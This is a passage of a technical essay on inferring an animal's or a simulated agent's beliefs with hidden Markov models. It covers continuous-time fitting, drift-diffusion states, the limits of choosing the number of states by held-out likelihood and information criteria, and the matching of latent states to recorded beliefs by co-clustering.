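Statisticians call the distribution of this sum the Erlang distribution. No other arrangement of n states with constant rates does better, even with branches and loops. O'Cinneide (1991), in *Phase-Type Distributions and Majorization*, credits the proof to Aldous and Shepp, and He, Horváth and colleagues, in *Moment Bounds of PH Distributions with Infinite or Finite Support*, state the result as a lower limit of 1/n on the square of the ratio. For the 12-second wait, the limit works out as follows:

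| States in the chain | Smallest possible ratio | Standard deviation of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 seconds |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6 seconds |
| 16 | 0.25 | 3 seconds |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2 seconds |

Precise timing therefore inflates the number of states. The forager with a ratio of 0.25 needs 16 of them to reproduce one wait at one box, although its rule is simply to press at 0.7. (The limit applies to continuous time. With one-second steps, twelve states that each lead to the next with certainty give a wait of exactly 12 seconds.)

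The extra states track the belief to some extent. In the 16-state chain each state lasts 0.75 seconds on average, so the forager typically leaves the fourth state with a belief of about 0.26, the eighth with 0.45 and the twelfth with 0.59. But the number of states needed also depends on how regular the waits are. If the forager had the same beliefs but more regular waits, with a ratio of standard deviation to mean of 0.1, the model would need 100 states. A researcher who chooses the number of states by how well the model fits may therefore mistake regular timing for a large number of distinct beliefs.

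Long chains also need a lot of data, since a model with 16 states and three actions can have 720 free transition probabilities. Fixing the layout of the chain in advance greatly reduces this number. The software package msmbayes, for example, uses chained states to approximate Weibull and gamma dwell times, and describes each distribution with only two parameters. According to its documentation, the data may not identify more than two when researchers observe the state only occasionally.

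### Fitting rates in continuous time

Kumar and Pitkow let the latent state change at any moment, partly because small time steps make a discrete model awkward. With steps of a tenth of a second, a state that lasts 12 seconds on average persists with a probability of 0.992 at each step, which leaves only 0.008 for all transitions to other states.

Their model replaces the transition matrix for each action with a generator, a matrix of rates per second. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the rate of moving from state i to state j, and each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that state. For a forager that is staying put, a two-state generator might be

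| | To low | To high |
|---|---|---|
| From low | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| From high | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The low state then lasts 5 seconds on average and the high state 20. The matrix exponential turns these rates into transition probabilities for an interval of any length:

P(t) = exp(At) = I + At + (At)²/2 + …

A forager that starts in the low state has a 0.315 probability of being in the high state after two seconds. Multiplying the rate of rising by the time would give 0.4, which is too large because the forager cannot rise a second time until it has fallen, and because it sometimes falls back to low within the two seconds.

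To fit the rates, the observer could divide time into a regular grid and use an ordinary HMM. Rao and Teh (2012), in *Fast MCMC Sampling for Markov Jump Processes and Extensions*, point out that a coarse grid biases the estimates, since the state can change only at the grid points, while a fine one makes the chain very long. They use a random grid instead, through a technique called uniformization. The observer chooses a rate Ω at least as large as the fastest rate of leaving any state and scatters possible jump times at that rate. At each of these times the state moves according to

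B = I + A/Ω

With Ω = 0.4, twice the fastest rate in the example, there is one possible jump every 2.5 seconds on average. At each one, the matrix B gives a 0.5 probability of moving from low to high and a 0.125 probability of moving from high to low. Otherwise the state stays the same, and the jump is called "virtual". These probabilities reproduce the example's rates, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 per second from low to high and 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05 per second from high to low.

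The random grid also gives the correct probabilities. The probabilities of zero, one and two possible jumps in two seconds are 0.449, 0.359 and 0.144, and the chances of being in high after that many jumps are 0, 0.5 and 0.688. Multiplying each pair and adding the products for every number of possible jumps gives 0.315, the same as the matrix exponential. So a random grid can be coarse without distorting the process. A ten-minute record would have about 240 possible jumps, compared with 6,000 steps of a tenth of a second.

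Kumar and Pitkow build their fitting method on this idea. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw possible jump times from the current model and merge them with the times of the recorded events.
2. Run EM on the resulting chain, with a separate matrix for each action, to obtain a new B and new observation probabilities.
3. Convert each new B back into rates with A = (B − I)Ω, using the old value of Ω.
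4. Draw fresh jump times from the new rates.

The last step matters because a single draw of jump times would bias the estimates. Suppose EM on the example raises the chance of moving from low to high from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the chance of moving back from 0.125 to 0.1. Subtracting the identity matrix from the new transition matrix and multiplying by 0.4 gives new rates of 0.24 and 0.04 per second. The average stay falls from 5 seconds to 4.2 in low and rises from 20 seconds to 25 in high.

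Step 1 can cause an error if the fitted matrix B also applies at recorded events. In Rao and Teh's method, an observation recorded between two possible jumps changes the probability of each state but gives the state no extra opportunity to jump. Applying B at recorded events adds such opportunities, so steps occur at a higher rate than Ω. With 240 sampled times and 60 recorded events, the conversion in step 3 would make the rates about 20% too low. Rao and Teh avoid this by discarding the virtual jumps before updating the rates, which then depend only on the time spent in each state and the number of moves out of it.

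Their paper also shows how to use periods when nothing happens. In one of its models, each state produces events at its own constant rate r, and an interval of length Δ with k events contributes

rᵏ exp(−rΔ)

to the likelihood of that state. If a forager presses 0.05 times per second in low and 0.5 times per second in high, four seconds without a press have a probability of 0.82 in low and 0.14 in high. An observer who had thought the two states equally likely would now put the probability of high at 0.14.

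### Is the fitted model semi-Markov?

Kumar and Pitkow's description of the method mistakenly calls the generator "skew symmetric", which would mean that Aᵢⱼ = −Aⱼᵢ. If the rate from low to high were 0.2, the rate from high to low would then have to be −0.2, and a negative rate is meaningless. The defining property of a generator is that its rows sum to zero, as in the example. (Rao and Teh have the columns sum to zero, because they list the destination first.) The mistake seems harmless, because the rows of B sum to one, which automatically gives (B − I)Ω the right form.

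Kumar and Pitkow call their model a switching semi-Markov process and give its ability to capture non-exponential intervals as a main advantage. But the rates are constant for any one action, and they describe using Gillespie's algorithm to draw each dwell time from the total rate of leaving the state. The method comes from Rao and Teh, who make that draw from an exponential distribution and mention semi-Markov processes only as a possible extension. So each latent state in the fitted model appears to have exponential dwell times while the action stays the same. A change of action can alter the rate partway through a dwell, but the forager's 12-second wait is one uninterrupted "stay" action.

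Realistic waits would then have to come from chains of states, which fits the "delay network" of waiting states that Kumar and Pitkow found in their macaque data. Because the model relies on chains, the 1/√n limit applies to it. A state in such a network may indicate how far the animal is through its wait. If the animal's belief grows with time, the state is a fair guide to that belief, but an animal that pressed every 12 seconds out of habit would produce the same chain.

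### Response times and hidden strategies

In many laboratory tasks the participant responds within a second or two of seeing something, so the belief has little time to grow. Response times are still informative, because people tend to take longer over closely balanced choices. Drift-diffusion models describe the decision as a running total of noisy evidence that starts between two boundaries, one for each option, and drifts until it reaches one. The boundary it reaches determines the choice, and the response time is the time it takes to get there plus a fixed allowance for seeing and moving.

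*Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (Bian, Guo and Wang, 2025) combines this model with two hidden states. The data come from a clinical trial of treatments for depression, which also included healthy volunteers. Each participant judged 200 times whether a cartoon face had a short or a long mouth. The difference was slight, and correct answers for the short mouth earned rewards more often. In the "engaged" state, the participant learns the expected reward of each response, and the difference between these expected rewards sets the drift. In the "lapsed" state, the drift is zero and the total starts midway between the boundaries, so both responses are equally likely.

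The response times separate explanations that the choices can't. For an engaged participant with no initial bias,

P(option 1) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−αv)]

where α is the distance between the boundaries and v is the drift. Take one participant with a boundary distance of 1 and a drift of 1, and another with a distance of 2 and a drift of 0.5. Both choose option 1 with probability 0.73. But if time is in seconds and the noise has its standard size, the first takes 0.23 seconds on average to decide and the second takes 0.92. The second participant is more cautious and gets weaker evidence, and the two differences cancel out in the choices.

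In this study, participants with depression were engaged less often than the healthy volunteers and took longer to decide when they were engaged. Measures of brain activity correlated with how participants made decisions in the engaged state but not in the lapsed state. The model did not use the brain data to separate the two states, so this is some evidence that the distinction between them is real.

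*Shared Hidden-factor Information Framework for Multiple Behavioral Tasks* (Bian, Wang and Guo, 2026) added a second task from the same study. Participants reported the direction of a central arrow and ignored the arrows around it, which pointed the other way on 24 of the 70 trials in each of five blocks. People who were slow in one task tended to be slow in the other, with correlations of 0.573 among participants with depression and 0.758 among healthy volunteers. The model therefore includes hidden factors for each person that influence caution and initial bias in both tasks, while the hidden states change from trial to trial within each task.

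In simulations, the joint model estimated its parameters more accurately than separate models for each task did. In the real data, participants with depression were less engaged in the face task and less focused in the arrow task. Participants also responded more slowly when they were engaged and focused, so a slow response alone is not a sign of inattention. The raw response times did not predict who would respond to treatment. The shared parameters showed patterns that Bian and colleagues call only suggestive.

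The hidden states in both studies are strategies and levels of attention. The quantity closest to a belief is the expected reward that drives the drift, and the researchers specified in advance how it changes after each outcome. Discovering what a person has come to expect requires a different approach.

### Recovering an internal model from response times

Török, Nagy and colleagues (2022) used response times to infer what people expected in *Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models*. A stimulus appeared at one of four places on a screen, and the participant pressed the matching key as quickly as possible. Since the right answer was always visible, the key pressed revealed little about what the participant had expected. The speed of the response revealed more, because people respond faster to what they expect.

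The order of the locations followed a rule that nobody explained to the participants. On odd-numbered trials, the locations followed a fixed sequence of four, and on even-numbered trials they were random. Someone who knew the rule and their place in the sequence could predict the location on every odd trial with certainty. Participants completed 25 blocks of 85 trials on each of eight days, followed by two sessions with altered sequences.

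Török and colleagues used a hidden Markov model (HMM) to represent the participant's understanding of the task. Its latent states are the hidden states that the participant thinks the sequence has. After each stimulus, the simulated participant updates its belief about these states and predicts the next location. The HMM is "infinite", meaning that the number of states is set by fitting the model, not by the researcher. A second component turns the predictions into response times. The more probable the participant considers a location, the shorter the average response time, with random variation around that average.

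The researchers first tested the method on simulated participants with three known internal models. It recovered their subjective probabilities accurately across a range of noise levels that included those of the real participants. They then fitted each real participant's internal model to ten blocks from a session and used it to predict response times in ten other blocks from the same day. For one example participant, the predictions accounted for 28% of the variation from trial to trial. Some of the remaining variation is outside the reach of any model of expectations, such as chance differences in how fast the person reacted.

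Comparing each fitted model with two simpler ones showed how people's expectations changed. One was an ideal observer that knew the true structure of the sequence. The other was a Markov model, which predicts the next location from the present one, a natural guess that is useless here because fixed locations alternate with random ones. Early in training, participants' response times followed the Markov model more closely. Over the following days, the ideal observer gradually became the better match, at a pace that varied widely from person to person. A researcher who had assumed from the start that participants knew the true structure would have been wrong about their beliefs for much of the experiment.

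## Choosing the number of states by held-out likelihood

Török and colleagues determine the number of latent states as part of the fitting procedure. Most hidden-state models require the number in advance, so the observer fits the model with two states, three states and so on, then chooses among the results. This choice affects any interpretation of the states as beliefs, because a model with too few states combines a forager's low and middling expectations of food in one state, while a model with too many splits a single expectation across several.

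Kumar and Pitkow choose the number of states by held-out log-likelihood, the log of the probability that a fitted model assigns to data not used to fit it. They add states until this score stops improving.

### Why the training data cannot decide

A larger model can always match a smaller one on the data used to fit them both. In the cut-down foraging task, with its low and high states, an observer could add a third state and set the chance of entering it to zero, which leaves the likelihood unchanged. The third state could also be an exact copy of high that takes over some of its visits. As van Havre, Rousseau and colleagues (2016), in *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states*, point out, infinitely many settings of the larger model reproduce the smaller one in ways like these. The best three-state fit is therefore at least as good as the best two-state fit, and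 it is usually a little better because the spare parameters adapt to accidents of the record. (If a fit with more states has a lower training likelihood, the search has stopped at a local maximum.)

For example, suppose a forager presses or stays at random, with equal probability, for 20 steps. The correct model has one state and gives these 20 actions a probability of about one in a million. A model with 20 states, each leading to the next with certainty and each producing the action recorded at that step, gives them a probability of 1. But it gives the forager's next 20 actions a probability of zero unless they repeat the first 20 exactly.

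### The procedure

Held-out data expose this kind of overfitting. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the record into whole sessions or blocks and set some of them aside, often a fifth.
2. Fit each candidate number of states to the remaining sessions, with many restarts.
3. Hold the parameters fixed and use the forward recursion to compute the likelihood of each held-out session.
4. Set aside a different fifth and repeat, until every session has been held out once, then average the scores.
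5. Plot the average against the number of states and look for a peak or a plateau.

The first step holds out whole sessions because neighbouring time steps are closely related. If a latent state usually lasts 10 seconds and the observer holds out single seconds at random, the observer can predict most of what happens in each one from the seconds on either side. Holding out whole sessions also tests whether the states carry over to a day when the animal was hungrier or more tired.

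Researchers often convert the score into bits per trial:

score = (log L_test − log L₀) ÷ (n_test × log 2)

Here n_test is the number of held-out trials and L₀ is the likelihood under a simple baseline, such as a fixed probability for each choice. A score of 0.1 means the model typically gave the recorded choice a probability about 7% higher than the baseline did.

As the number of states grows, the score usually rises steeply and then levels off. It may eventually fall, because a model with more states has more parameters to fit to the same data. With a very long record, extra states do little harm, so the score may have no clear peak. Kumar and Pitkow describe their rule both as finding where the score stops improving and as finding its maximum, and these can give different answers. If the score rose steeply up to five states and then slowly until nine, the first description would give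 five states and the second nine.

Each decision based on the held-out data, including when to stop fitting, adapts the model a little to those data, so the winning model's score slightly overestimates its performance on new data. A third set of sessions, not used until these decisions are final, would give a fair estimate.

### Correcting the training likelihood by formula

A quicker alternative is to fit each model once to all the data and subtract a penalty for its size. With p for the number of free parameters and n for the number of observations, Pohle and colleagues define three criteria, each of which favours the model with the lowest value:

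AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log n

ICL = −2 log L(x, ŝ) + p log n

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well a model would predict new data. A fitted model does better on its training data than on new data, and under standard conditions the gap in log-likelihood is about equal to the number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) estimates which model is most likely to be true, and its penalty grows with the number of observations. If a third state adds six parameters and there are 5,000 observations, AIC favors the third state when the log-likelihood rises by more than 6, while BIC requires a rise of more than 25.6.

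The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) replaces L with the joint probability of the record x and the most probable path through the latent states, ŝ. This joint probability equals L times the probability of the path given the record, so

ICL = BIC − 2 log P(ŝ | x)

The additional term is small when the record leaves little doubt about the path and grows as the states become easier to confuse, so ICL favours clearly distinct states.

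### Tests with a known number of states

Simulated data can test this method directly because the researcher sets the number of states. Kumar and Pitkow generated a sequence of about 5,000 steps from their own type of model, with five latent states, two possible outputs and two transition matrices. The held-out log-likelihood began to level off at five states. They call this a basic check, and the conditions were favourable because the sequence was long for a model with about 45 free parameters.

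A second test comes from Le, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning*. Mice turned a wheel left or right, and only one direction earned water. After 15 to 25 trials, or more if the mouse was doing badly, the rewarded direction switched without warning. The researchers' model, blockHMM, assigns one latent state to each whole block of trials. The state determines how the probability of a correct choice rises after a switch:

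P(correct on trial t) = ε + (1 − 2ε) ÷ [1 + exp(−α(t − s))]

Each state is described by the delay s before the mouse switches, the steepness α of the change, and the rate ε of lapses after the switch. Le and colleagues simulated an agent with three such states. In one it chose almost at random, in another it switched quickly, and in the third it switched sharply but only after about nine trials. They generated 1,000 blocks of 30 trials, fitted the model to 80% of the blocks and scored it on the other 20%. The score was highest with three states, and the fitted curves, transition probabilities and state sequence closely matched the true ones.

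The same procedure gave between two and six states for each of 21 real mice. The researchers tried no more than six, so for some mice the score might have kept rising with more states.

Even when the number of states in the blockHMM is correct, it is the number of strategies rather than beliefs, and a single strategy can involve many beliefs. Le and colleagues compare the fitted states with simulated agents, some of which, after every trial, update their estimate of the probability that the left side is rewarded. Such an agent's belief shifts from one side to the other within a block, while its blockHMM state stays the same.

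Each of these tests used one simulated agent, so neither shows how often the method succeeds. Langrock, Kneib and colleagues (2013) ran theirs 500 times in *Nonparametric inference in hidden Markov models using P-splines*. Each run produced 800 observations from two states with overlapping distributions, one of which had two peaks. Their model built each distribution from smooth curves, which let the distribution take almost any shape. Cross-validation, which holds out different parts of the data in turn, chose the correct two-state model in 459 runs and a three-state model in the other 41. The candidates did not include models with four or more states, so larger errors were impossible.

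Langrock and colleagues had a single series in each run and no sessions to set aside, so they held out a random 10% of the observations, treated them as missing during fitting, and repeated this ten times. The method follows *Selecting hidden Markov model state number with cross-validated likelihood* (Celeux and Durand, 2008). According to Pohle and colleagues, Celeux and Durand's simulations did not show cross-validation to be better than BIC at finding a suitable number of states.

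In all three tests, the fitted model could represent the simulated process, but a model of a real animal will almost always leave something out.

### When the model leaves something out

Pohle and colleagues simulated the consequences for an animal with two states, roughly resting and travelling, in which its steps averaged 0.5 and 4 units in length. At each time step, it changed state with probability 0.1. They left this process unchanged in one scenario and altered one feature of it in each of seven others, always keeping two true states. They then fitted ordinary HMMs with two to five states that ignored the alterations. They simulated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations for each scenario and ran each fit from 150 starting points. The table gives the percentage of data sets for which each criterion correctly chose two states.

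| Feature missing from the fitted model | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 100 | 100 |
| Differences between individuals | 3 | 79 | 96 |
| Outliers in 0.5% of observations | 0 | 30 | 58 |
| Heavy tail in one state's step lengths | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Daily cycle in the transition probabilities | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Non-geometric dwell times in one state | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Dependence on the last two states | 0 | 2 | 92 |
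| Correlation between steps within a state | 0 | 5 | 100 |

Dwell times matter most for a forager that waits. In the dwell-time scenario, the durations of one state came from a Poisson distribution with a mean of three steps. AIC selected three states in 14% of the data sets, four in 74% and five in 12%, while BIC always selected three. The additional states let an ordinary HMM approximate the true dwell times, just as chained states approximate the forager's 12-second wait.

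The third state captured more than noise. BIC selects a third state only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 25.6, and none did so in 100 data sets where the model was correct. With the wrong dwell times, a third state improved the model's predictions, so held-out likelihood would very probably have favoured at least three states too. Any state that improves prediction raises a good predictive score, whether the improvement comes from a belief, a daily rhythm or a few bad measurements.

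Pohle and colleagues didn't run cross-validation, partly because it takes a lot of computing and partly because Stone proved in 1977 that it is equivalent to AIC for very large samples. If the equivalence held here, cross-validation would choose the right number of states only 37% of the time, even with a correct model. That is probably too pessimistic, because AIC chose too many states in 63% of data sets, whereas under its standard conditions an unnecessary state with six parameters should be accepted over the two-state model in about 6%.

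The standard conditions fail because a model with a surplus state has no unique best set of parameters. Van Havre and colleagues cite a proof that the likelihood ratio, the usual measure of improvement, has no upper limit even when comparing one state with two. Fitting noise with surplus states can therefore raise the likelihood by more than AIC allows for. Scoring models on held-out data would penalize this overfitting, which may help to explain why cross-validation did much better in Langrock and colleagues' simulation, although the two studies also differed in their data and candidate models.

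ICL has the best record in the table, but it can choose too few states when states overlap. In two further simulations with three overlapping states, it chose only two in 64% and 62% of data sets, while BIC chose all three in 98% and 100%. ICL is likely to have the same problem with beliefs. A forager that presses when its belief reaches 0.7 waits in much the same way at 0.3 and at 0.5, so a criterion that favours distinct-looking states would tend to merge those two beliefs.

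### Whales, muskoxen and the limits of a criterion

One remedy is to improve the rest of the model before choosing the number of states. Langrock and colleagues analyzed how fast a beaked whale moved up or down during each minute of a 48-hour recording. When they assumed a normal distribution in each state, BIC was lowest with seven states and AIC with ten, the most they tried. With flexible distributions, three states fitted about as well as the seven. They had settled on three partly because a fourth added no useful biological insight, so the two numbers were not chosen in the same way. Still, the similar fit shows that at least some of the seven states were compensating for the wrong shape of distribution. In a foraging experiment, the same could happen with an animal's position or speed, though not with a record of whether it pressed.

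Pohle and colleagues fitted models to 25,103 hourly positions of a muskox in Greenland. AIC and BIC both kept improving up to nine states, the most they tried. The five-state model had two nearly motionless states, with average steps of 3.4 and 10.8 metres, but the collar's location error was about 10 metres. Going from four states to five lowered BIC by 517 but raised ICL's penalty for ambiguous paths by 1,605, so ICL was lowest with four states.

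The researchers concluded that either three or four states was reasonable. They recommend deciding on a plausible range in advance, inspecting every fitted model, and checking which features of the data each one misses. They then recommend using the criteria as a guide, alongside expert knowledge and the purpose of the study. If no model is clearly preferable, they advise reporting several. They accept that some personal judgment is unavoidable.

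### Good predictions from the wrong dynamics

Even a model that predicts almost perfectly can contain states and transitions that the true process lacks. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, studied this with "teacher" and "student" HMMs. The teacher cycled through four states, moving to the next with a probability of about 0.97 at each step. In each state, every simulated neuron had its own probability of firing. The researchers trained 400 students, with 4 to 15 states, on 2,000 ten-step trials.

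Each student's score was how well it predicted the activity of 50 neurons in new trials from the activity of 20 others. This is a form of held-out likelihood in which both trials and some neurons are held out. All the students scored well, and the larger ones tended to score slightly better.

Dabholkar and Barak then compared each student's latent states with the teacher's in both directions:

- **From student to teacher:** they used the student's state probabilities at each moment to predict the teacher's. This worked well for nearly all the students, and best for those with the highest predictive scores.
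- **From teacher to student:** they used the teacher's state probabilities to predict the student's. The errors varied widely and had little connection with the predictive scores.

The students had captured the teacher's states, but many also had extra ones. One poor student had eight states. Four of them formed the correct ring, but trials often began in other states and passed through several before reaching it. This did not worsen the predictions because those states produced the same neural activity as the states on the ring. A good student had ten states but rarely visited the extra ones. The number of states was therefore a poor guide to which student was closer to the teacher.

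The researchers devised a "few-shot" score to find the better students without looking at the teacher. They froze each student, took 50 neurons it had not been trained on, and estimated how active each neuron was in each latent state from only six trials. They measured how well these estimates predicted the new neurons' activity in the test trials, and averaged the results over many sets of six trials. Among students whose ordinary scores nearly matched the teacher's, those with higher few-shot scores had fewer extra dynamics. Making the ordinary test harder by supplying fewer neurons did not separate the students this way.

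The few-shot score works because duplicate states split the data. Suppose a neuron fires with probability 0.3 at both of two time steps. A student that uses one state for both steps can pool them, so six trials provide 12 observations and a standard error of 0.13. A student that uses a different state for each step has six observations per state and a standard error of 0.19. With k trials, the expected loss in log-likelihood is about 1/(2k) for the first student and 1/k for the second. Both losses shrink as k grows, so the two students score almost the same when there is plenty of data.

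### What carries over to behavior

The two-way comparison applies to any hidden-state model. If the fitted states predict a forager's beliefs, they contain information about those beliefs, but they may also reflect differences in hunger, fatigue or routes around the cage. Testing how well the beliefs predict the states would reveal this extra information.

The few-shot score is harder to apply to foraging data. A foraging record has a handful of variables rather than 120 neurons, so the observer would have to leave one out of the fit, perhaps head direction or running speed, and predict it from the latent states. The score might then penalize a model for making a real distinction. If an animal behaves identically at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.5 except that it is closer to pressing at 0.5, using separate states for the two beliefs would not improve predictions of head direction and would halve the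 data available for each state.

Some of the faults may also be less common in behavioral data. The poor student's detour began at the start of a trial, and its training data had 2,000 starts, whereas a forager's session starts once and may last an hour. But a single press every 12 seconds gives much less information about the current state than 20 neurons do at every step, so different transition matrices are more likely to predict equally well.

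Dabholkar and Barak's other technique may suit behavioral data better. For recordings from monkeys in a maze task, where there was no teacher model to compare against, they trained many neural networks and predicted each one's latent variables from those of the others. All good models should contain the true dynamics, but any extra dynamics should differ between models, so the model that the others predict best probably has the fewest extras. In the HMM simulations, this measure tracked the truth even better than the few-shot score. Its main drawback is that it requires training many models, but an observer who fits a small hidden-state model from 50 starting points already has them. It would not catch an error that all the models share, such as a chain of states that compensates for the wrong dwell times.

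### Four states or five

Researchers do not always choose the number of states with the highest score. Mohammadi and colleagues compared models of 37 mice by five-fold cross-validation, holding out whole sessions. Five states scored slightly higher than four, but they based their main analysis on four for simplicity and interpretability. Four of the five states closely resembled those in the four-state model, and the fifth, which they named "Past-choice", depended more on what the mouse had just done. They were interested in how mice used the stimulus and the bias of each block.

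A small difference in this score can still be strong statistical evidence. The researchers make this point when comparing models with and without transitions that depend on past events, where a gain of 0.015 bits per trial makes 400 trials about 64 times as probable under the better model, and 4,000 trials about 10¹⁸ times as probable. By the same arithmetic, a fifth state that added only 0.001 bits per trial would make 100,000 trials about 10³⁰ times as probable. The fifth state also looked similar across mice, which would be surprising if it were an accident of the data.

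The choice of four states therefore reflects the researchers' question. Someone studying beliefs might have included the fifth state, since it might help to tell whether a mouse repeats its last choice out of habit or because it believes the current block is still running.

### States created by the measurements

The settings of an experiment can also change the number of states selected. Schweiger, Saurabh and Pressé (2025), in *A cautious user's guide in applying HMMs to physical systems*, simulated a particle jostled by heat in a landscape with two valleys. They fitted HMMs to its recorded positions and used BIC to choose the number of states. With nearly ideal data, recorded at very short intervals and without measurement noise, they got five states, the most they allowed. When they averaged neighbouring measurements or added noise, they got two.

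The additional states came from the particle's smooth movement between the valleys, which an HMM can only approximate as a series of jumps. In a landscape with a single valley, BIC chose three states. A method that learns the number of states during fitting also found several. Both methods assume that states are discrete, so their agreement does not show that the number of states is right.

A forager's belief about food also changes smoothly while it waits, and recording its behavior involves similar choices of settings. Kumar and Pitkow sorted the macaques' positions into a limited number of locations before fitting their model. A finer division or a faster camera could increase the number of states without changing what the animals believed. Refitting the model with several settings would show how much the number of states depends on them. Schweiger and colleagues warn against adjusting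 the settings until the expected number appears, which would guarantee the answer.

The number of states selected also depends on the length of the recording. Going from nine states to ten in a model with three actions adds 54 transition probabilities. As a rough rule, estimating each one lowers the log-likelihood of new data of the same length by half a unit, for a total of 27 units. If the tenth state improves predictions by 0.002 units per one-second step, it offsets this loss after 13,500 steps, or just under four hours. An observer with one hour of data would therefore reject the tenth state, while an observer with ten hours would accept it, even if the forager behaved the same way throughout.

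### What a plateau in the likelihood means

If the held-out score for a forager levels off at eight states, then eight states predict this kind of record about as well as any larger number tried. That is a good reason to use eight states for prediction or as a starting point for interpretation.

The forager may have fewer or more beliefs than the model's eight states. The model may use several states to represent one wait of regular length, and other states may reflect hunger or a fault in the camera. Beliefs that lead to the same behavior can also share a state, and Kumar and Pitkow's simulated optimal agent needed fewer latent states than it had beliefs. A belief that rises continuously has no true number of states, so the number chosen reflects how much detail the data can support.

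The exact number of states matters less if the interpretation stays the same when the number changes. Suppose a model with eight states is refitted with nine. If the ninth state splits an existing one and leaves the others nearly unchanged, conclusions about those others do not depend on the choice between eight and nine. If adding it rearranges all the states, an apparent "high belief" state may be an artifact of the number chosen. Predictive scores cannot establish whether a stable state corresponds to a belief without some independent record of what the agent believed.

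## Simulated agents: matching unlabelled states to recorded beliefs

A simulated agent's program computes its beliefs and can save them, so inferred beliefs can be checked against the record. Data from real life include no such record. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) therefore treats success on simulated agents as a precondition for claims about real ones. Kumar and Pitkow ran a test on simulated agents before they studied macaques.

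### The forager and the fit

Their ground-truth agent plays the two-box task and keeps a belief about the food in each box. It stores these beliefs on a finite grid, and they diffuse a little, so a belief sometimes moves to a neighbouring bin at random. An observer who knew the agent's program could otherwise compute its beliefs exactly from what the agent saw and did, but because of diffusion the observer can only assign a probability to each bin. Wu and colleagues built the same feature into a companion forager.

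The agent chooses its actions by value iteration. This procedure starts with a guess at how much future reward each belief is worth, then improves the guess repeatedly:

V(b) ← max over a of { R(b, a) + d × [sum over b′ of p(b′ | b, a) V(b′)] }

R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, and d, which is just below 1, discounts later rewards. When the values stop changing, the best action at each belief is the one that achieves the maximum. Kumar and Pitkow call the agent near-optimal because of the grid and the diffusion.

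They then fitted their action-dependent model to the sequence the agent generated and chose the number of latent states by held-out likelihood. The model had no access to the agent's beliefs or its costs, and nothing in the fit required the states to follow Bayes' rule. It returned a set of numbered states, which the researchers had to match to beliefs afterwards. (Wu and colleagues' method assumes Bayesian updating, so its latent states are beliefs from the start.)

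### A translation table

To match the two sets of states, Kumar and Pitkow measured how often each latent state s occurred together with each recorded state c of the agent:

P(s, c) = (1/T) × sum over t of P(sₜ = s | record) × P(cₜ = c | record)

At each of the T time steps, the observer multiplies the probability of each latent state by the probability of each of the agent's states, then averages each product over the run. If the model gives state A a probability of 0.7 and state B a probability of 0.3 at a step where the agent's belief is certainly low, that step adds 0.7 to the entry for A and low, and 0.3 to the entry for B and low, before the division by T.

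Suppose there are only two latent states and two levels of belief, and the result is this:

| | Low belief | High belief |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| State B | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Dividing each row of the table by its total gives the probability of each belief given the latent state. The belief is low with probability 0.8 in state A and high with probability 0.9 in state B. An observer who guesses the more likely belief for each state is right 85% of the time, compared with 55% for one who always guesses "high".

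Mutual information gives a score that also works for larger tables. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the belief from learning the latent state:

I(s; b) = H(b) − H(b | s)

H is the entropy in bits. The belief is low 45% of the time, so its entropy is 0.99 bits. Once the latent state is known, the remaining entropy is 0.72 bits in state A and 0.47 in state B, averaging just under 0.60. The latent state therefore provides about 0.40 of the 0.99 bits of information about the belief.

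The score can be low even when the states are right. Suppose the two beliefs are equally common, and the model is always 80% sure of one of them and is right 80% of the time. The entries of the table are then 0.34, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.34, which gives only 0.10 bits. Using the model's probabilities directly as a forecast of the belief would give 0.28 bits. The table gives less because each state's row combines the steps where that state has a probability of 0.8 with the steps where it has a probability of 0.2.

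### Grouping the entries

A realistic table is too large to read. With ten levels of belief for each box, three locations and a note of whether the last press brought food, the agent would have 600 possible states. Kumar and Pitkow therefore grouped the rows and columns with a method from Dhillon, Mallela and Modha, in *Information-Theoretic Co-clustering*. Co-clustering assigns every row to a row group and every column to a column group, so as to lose as little mutual information as possible:

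loss = I(rows; columns) − I(row groups; column groups)

In the paper's example, grouping a six-by-six table into three row groups and two column groups preserves 0.60 of its 0.70 bits of information. The algorithm moves each row to the group whose typical distribution over the columns is closest to the row's own. It then does the same for the columns and repeats both steps. The information loss never increases, but the procedure can stop at a local minimum. Merging two beliefs loses no information if they occur with the latent states in the same proportions.

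The method can find real groups. Dhillon and colleagues applied it to 500 newsgroup posts from two political forums, grouping words and posts at the same time. It put 490 posts in the right group, compared with 324 when they grouped only the posts.

In the foraging experiment, the grouped table showed blocks that linked different latent states to different beliefs. Kumar and Pitkow conclude that their model can capture the agent's beliefs and how they change. They show the blocks as a picture but give no score for how well the states and beliefs agree, so a reader can't tell whether the latent states carried 40% or 90% of the information in the beliefs.

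Blocks alone are weak evidence, because sorting the rows and columns by group would bring large entries together even in a table of random numbers. The number of blocks is also uncertain. Kumar and Pitkow say they chose it by finding the minimum information loss. But with the best possible grouping, adding groups never increases the loss, which reaches zero when every row and column has its own group. Dhillon and colleagues take the number of groups as given and leave the question of how to choose it to future work. Kumar and Pitkow must have used some further rule, such as stopping where the loss levels off, to choose the number in the foraging experiment.

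### Do the states change as beliefs do?

Kumar and Pitkow also report that the latent states have dynamics that match those of the beliefs, but they add "not shown". The translation table makes it possible to check this claim. For each action, it predicts what the fitted transition matrix should be:

predicted P(s′ | s, a) = sum over c and c′ of P(c | s) P(c′ | c, a) P(s′ | c′)

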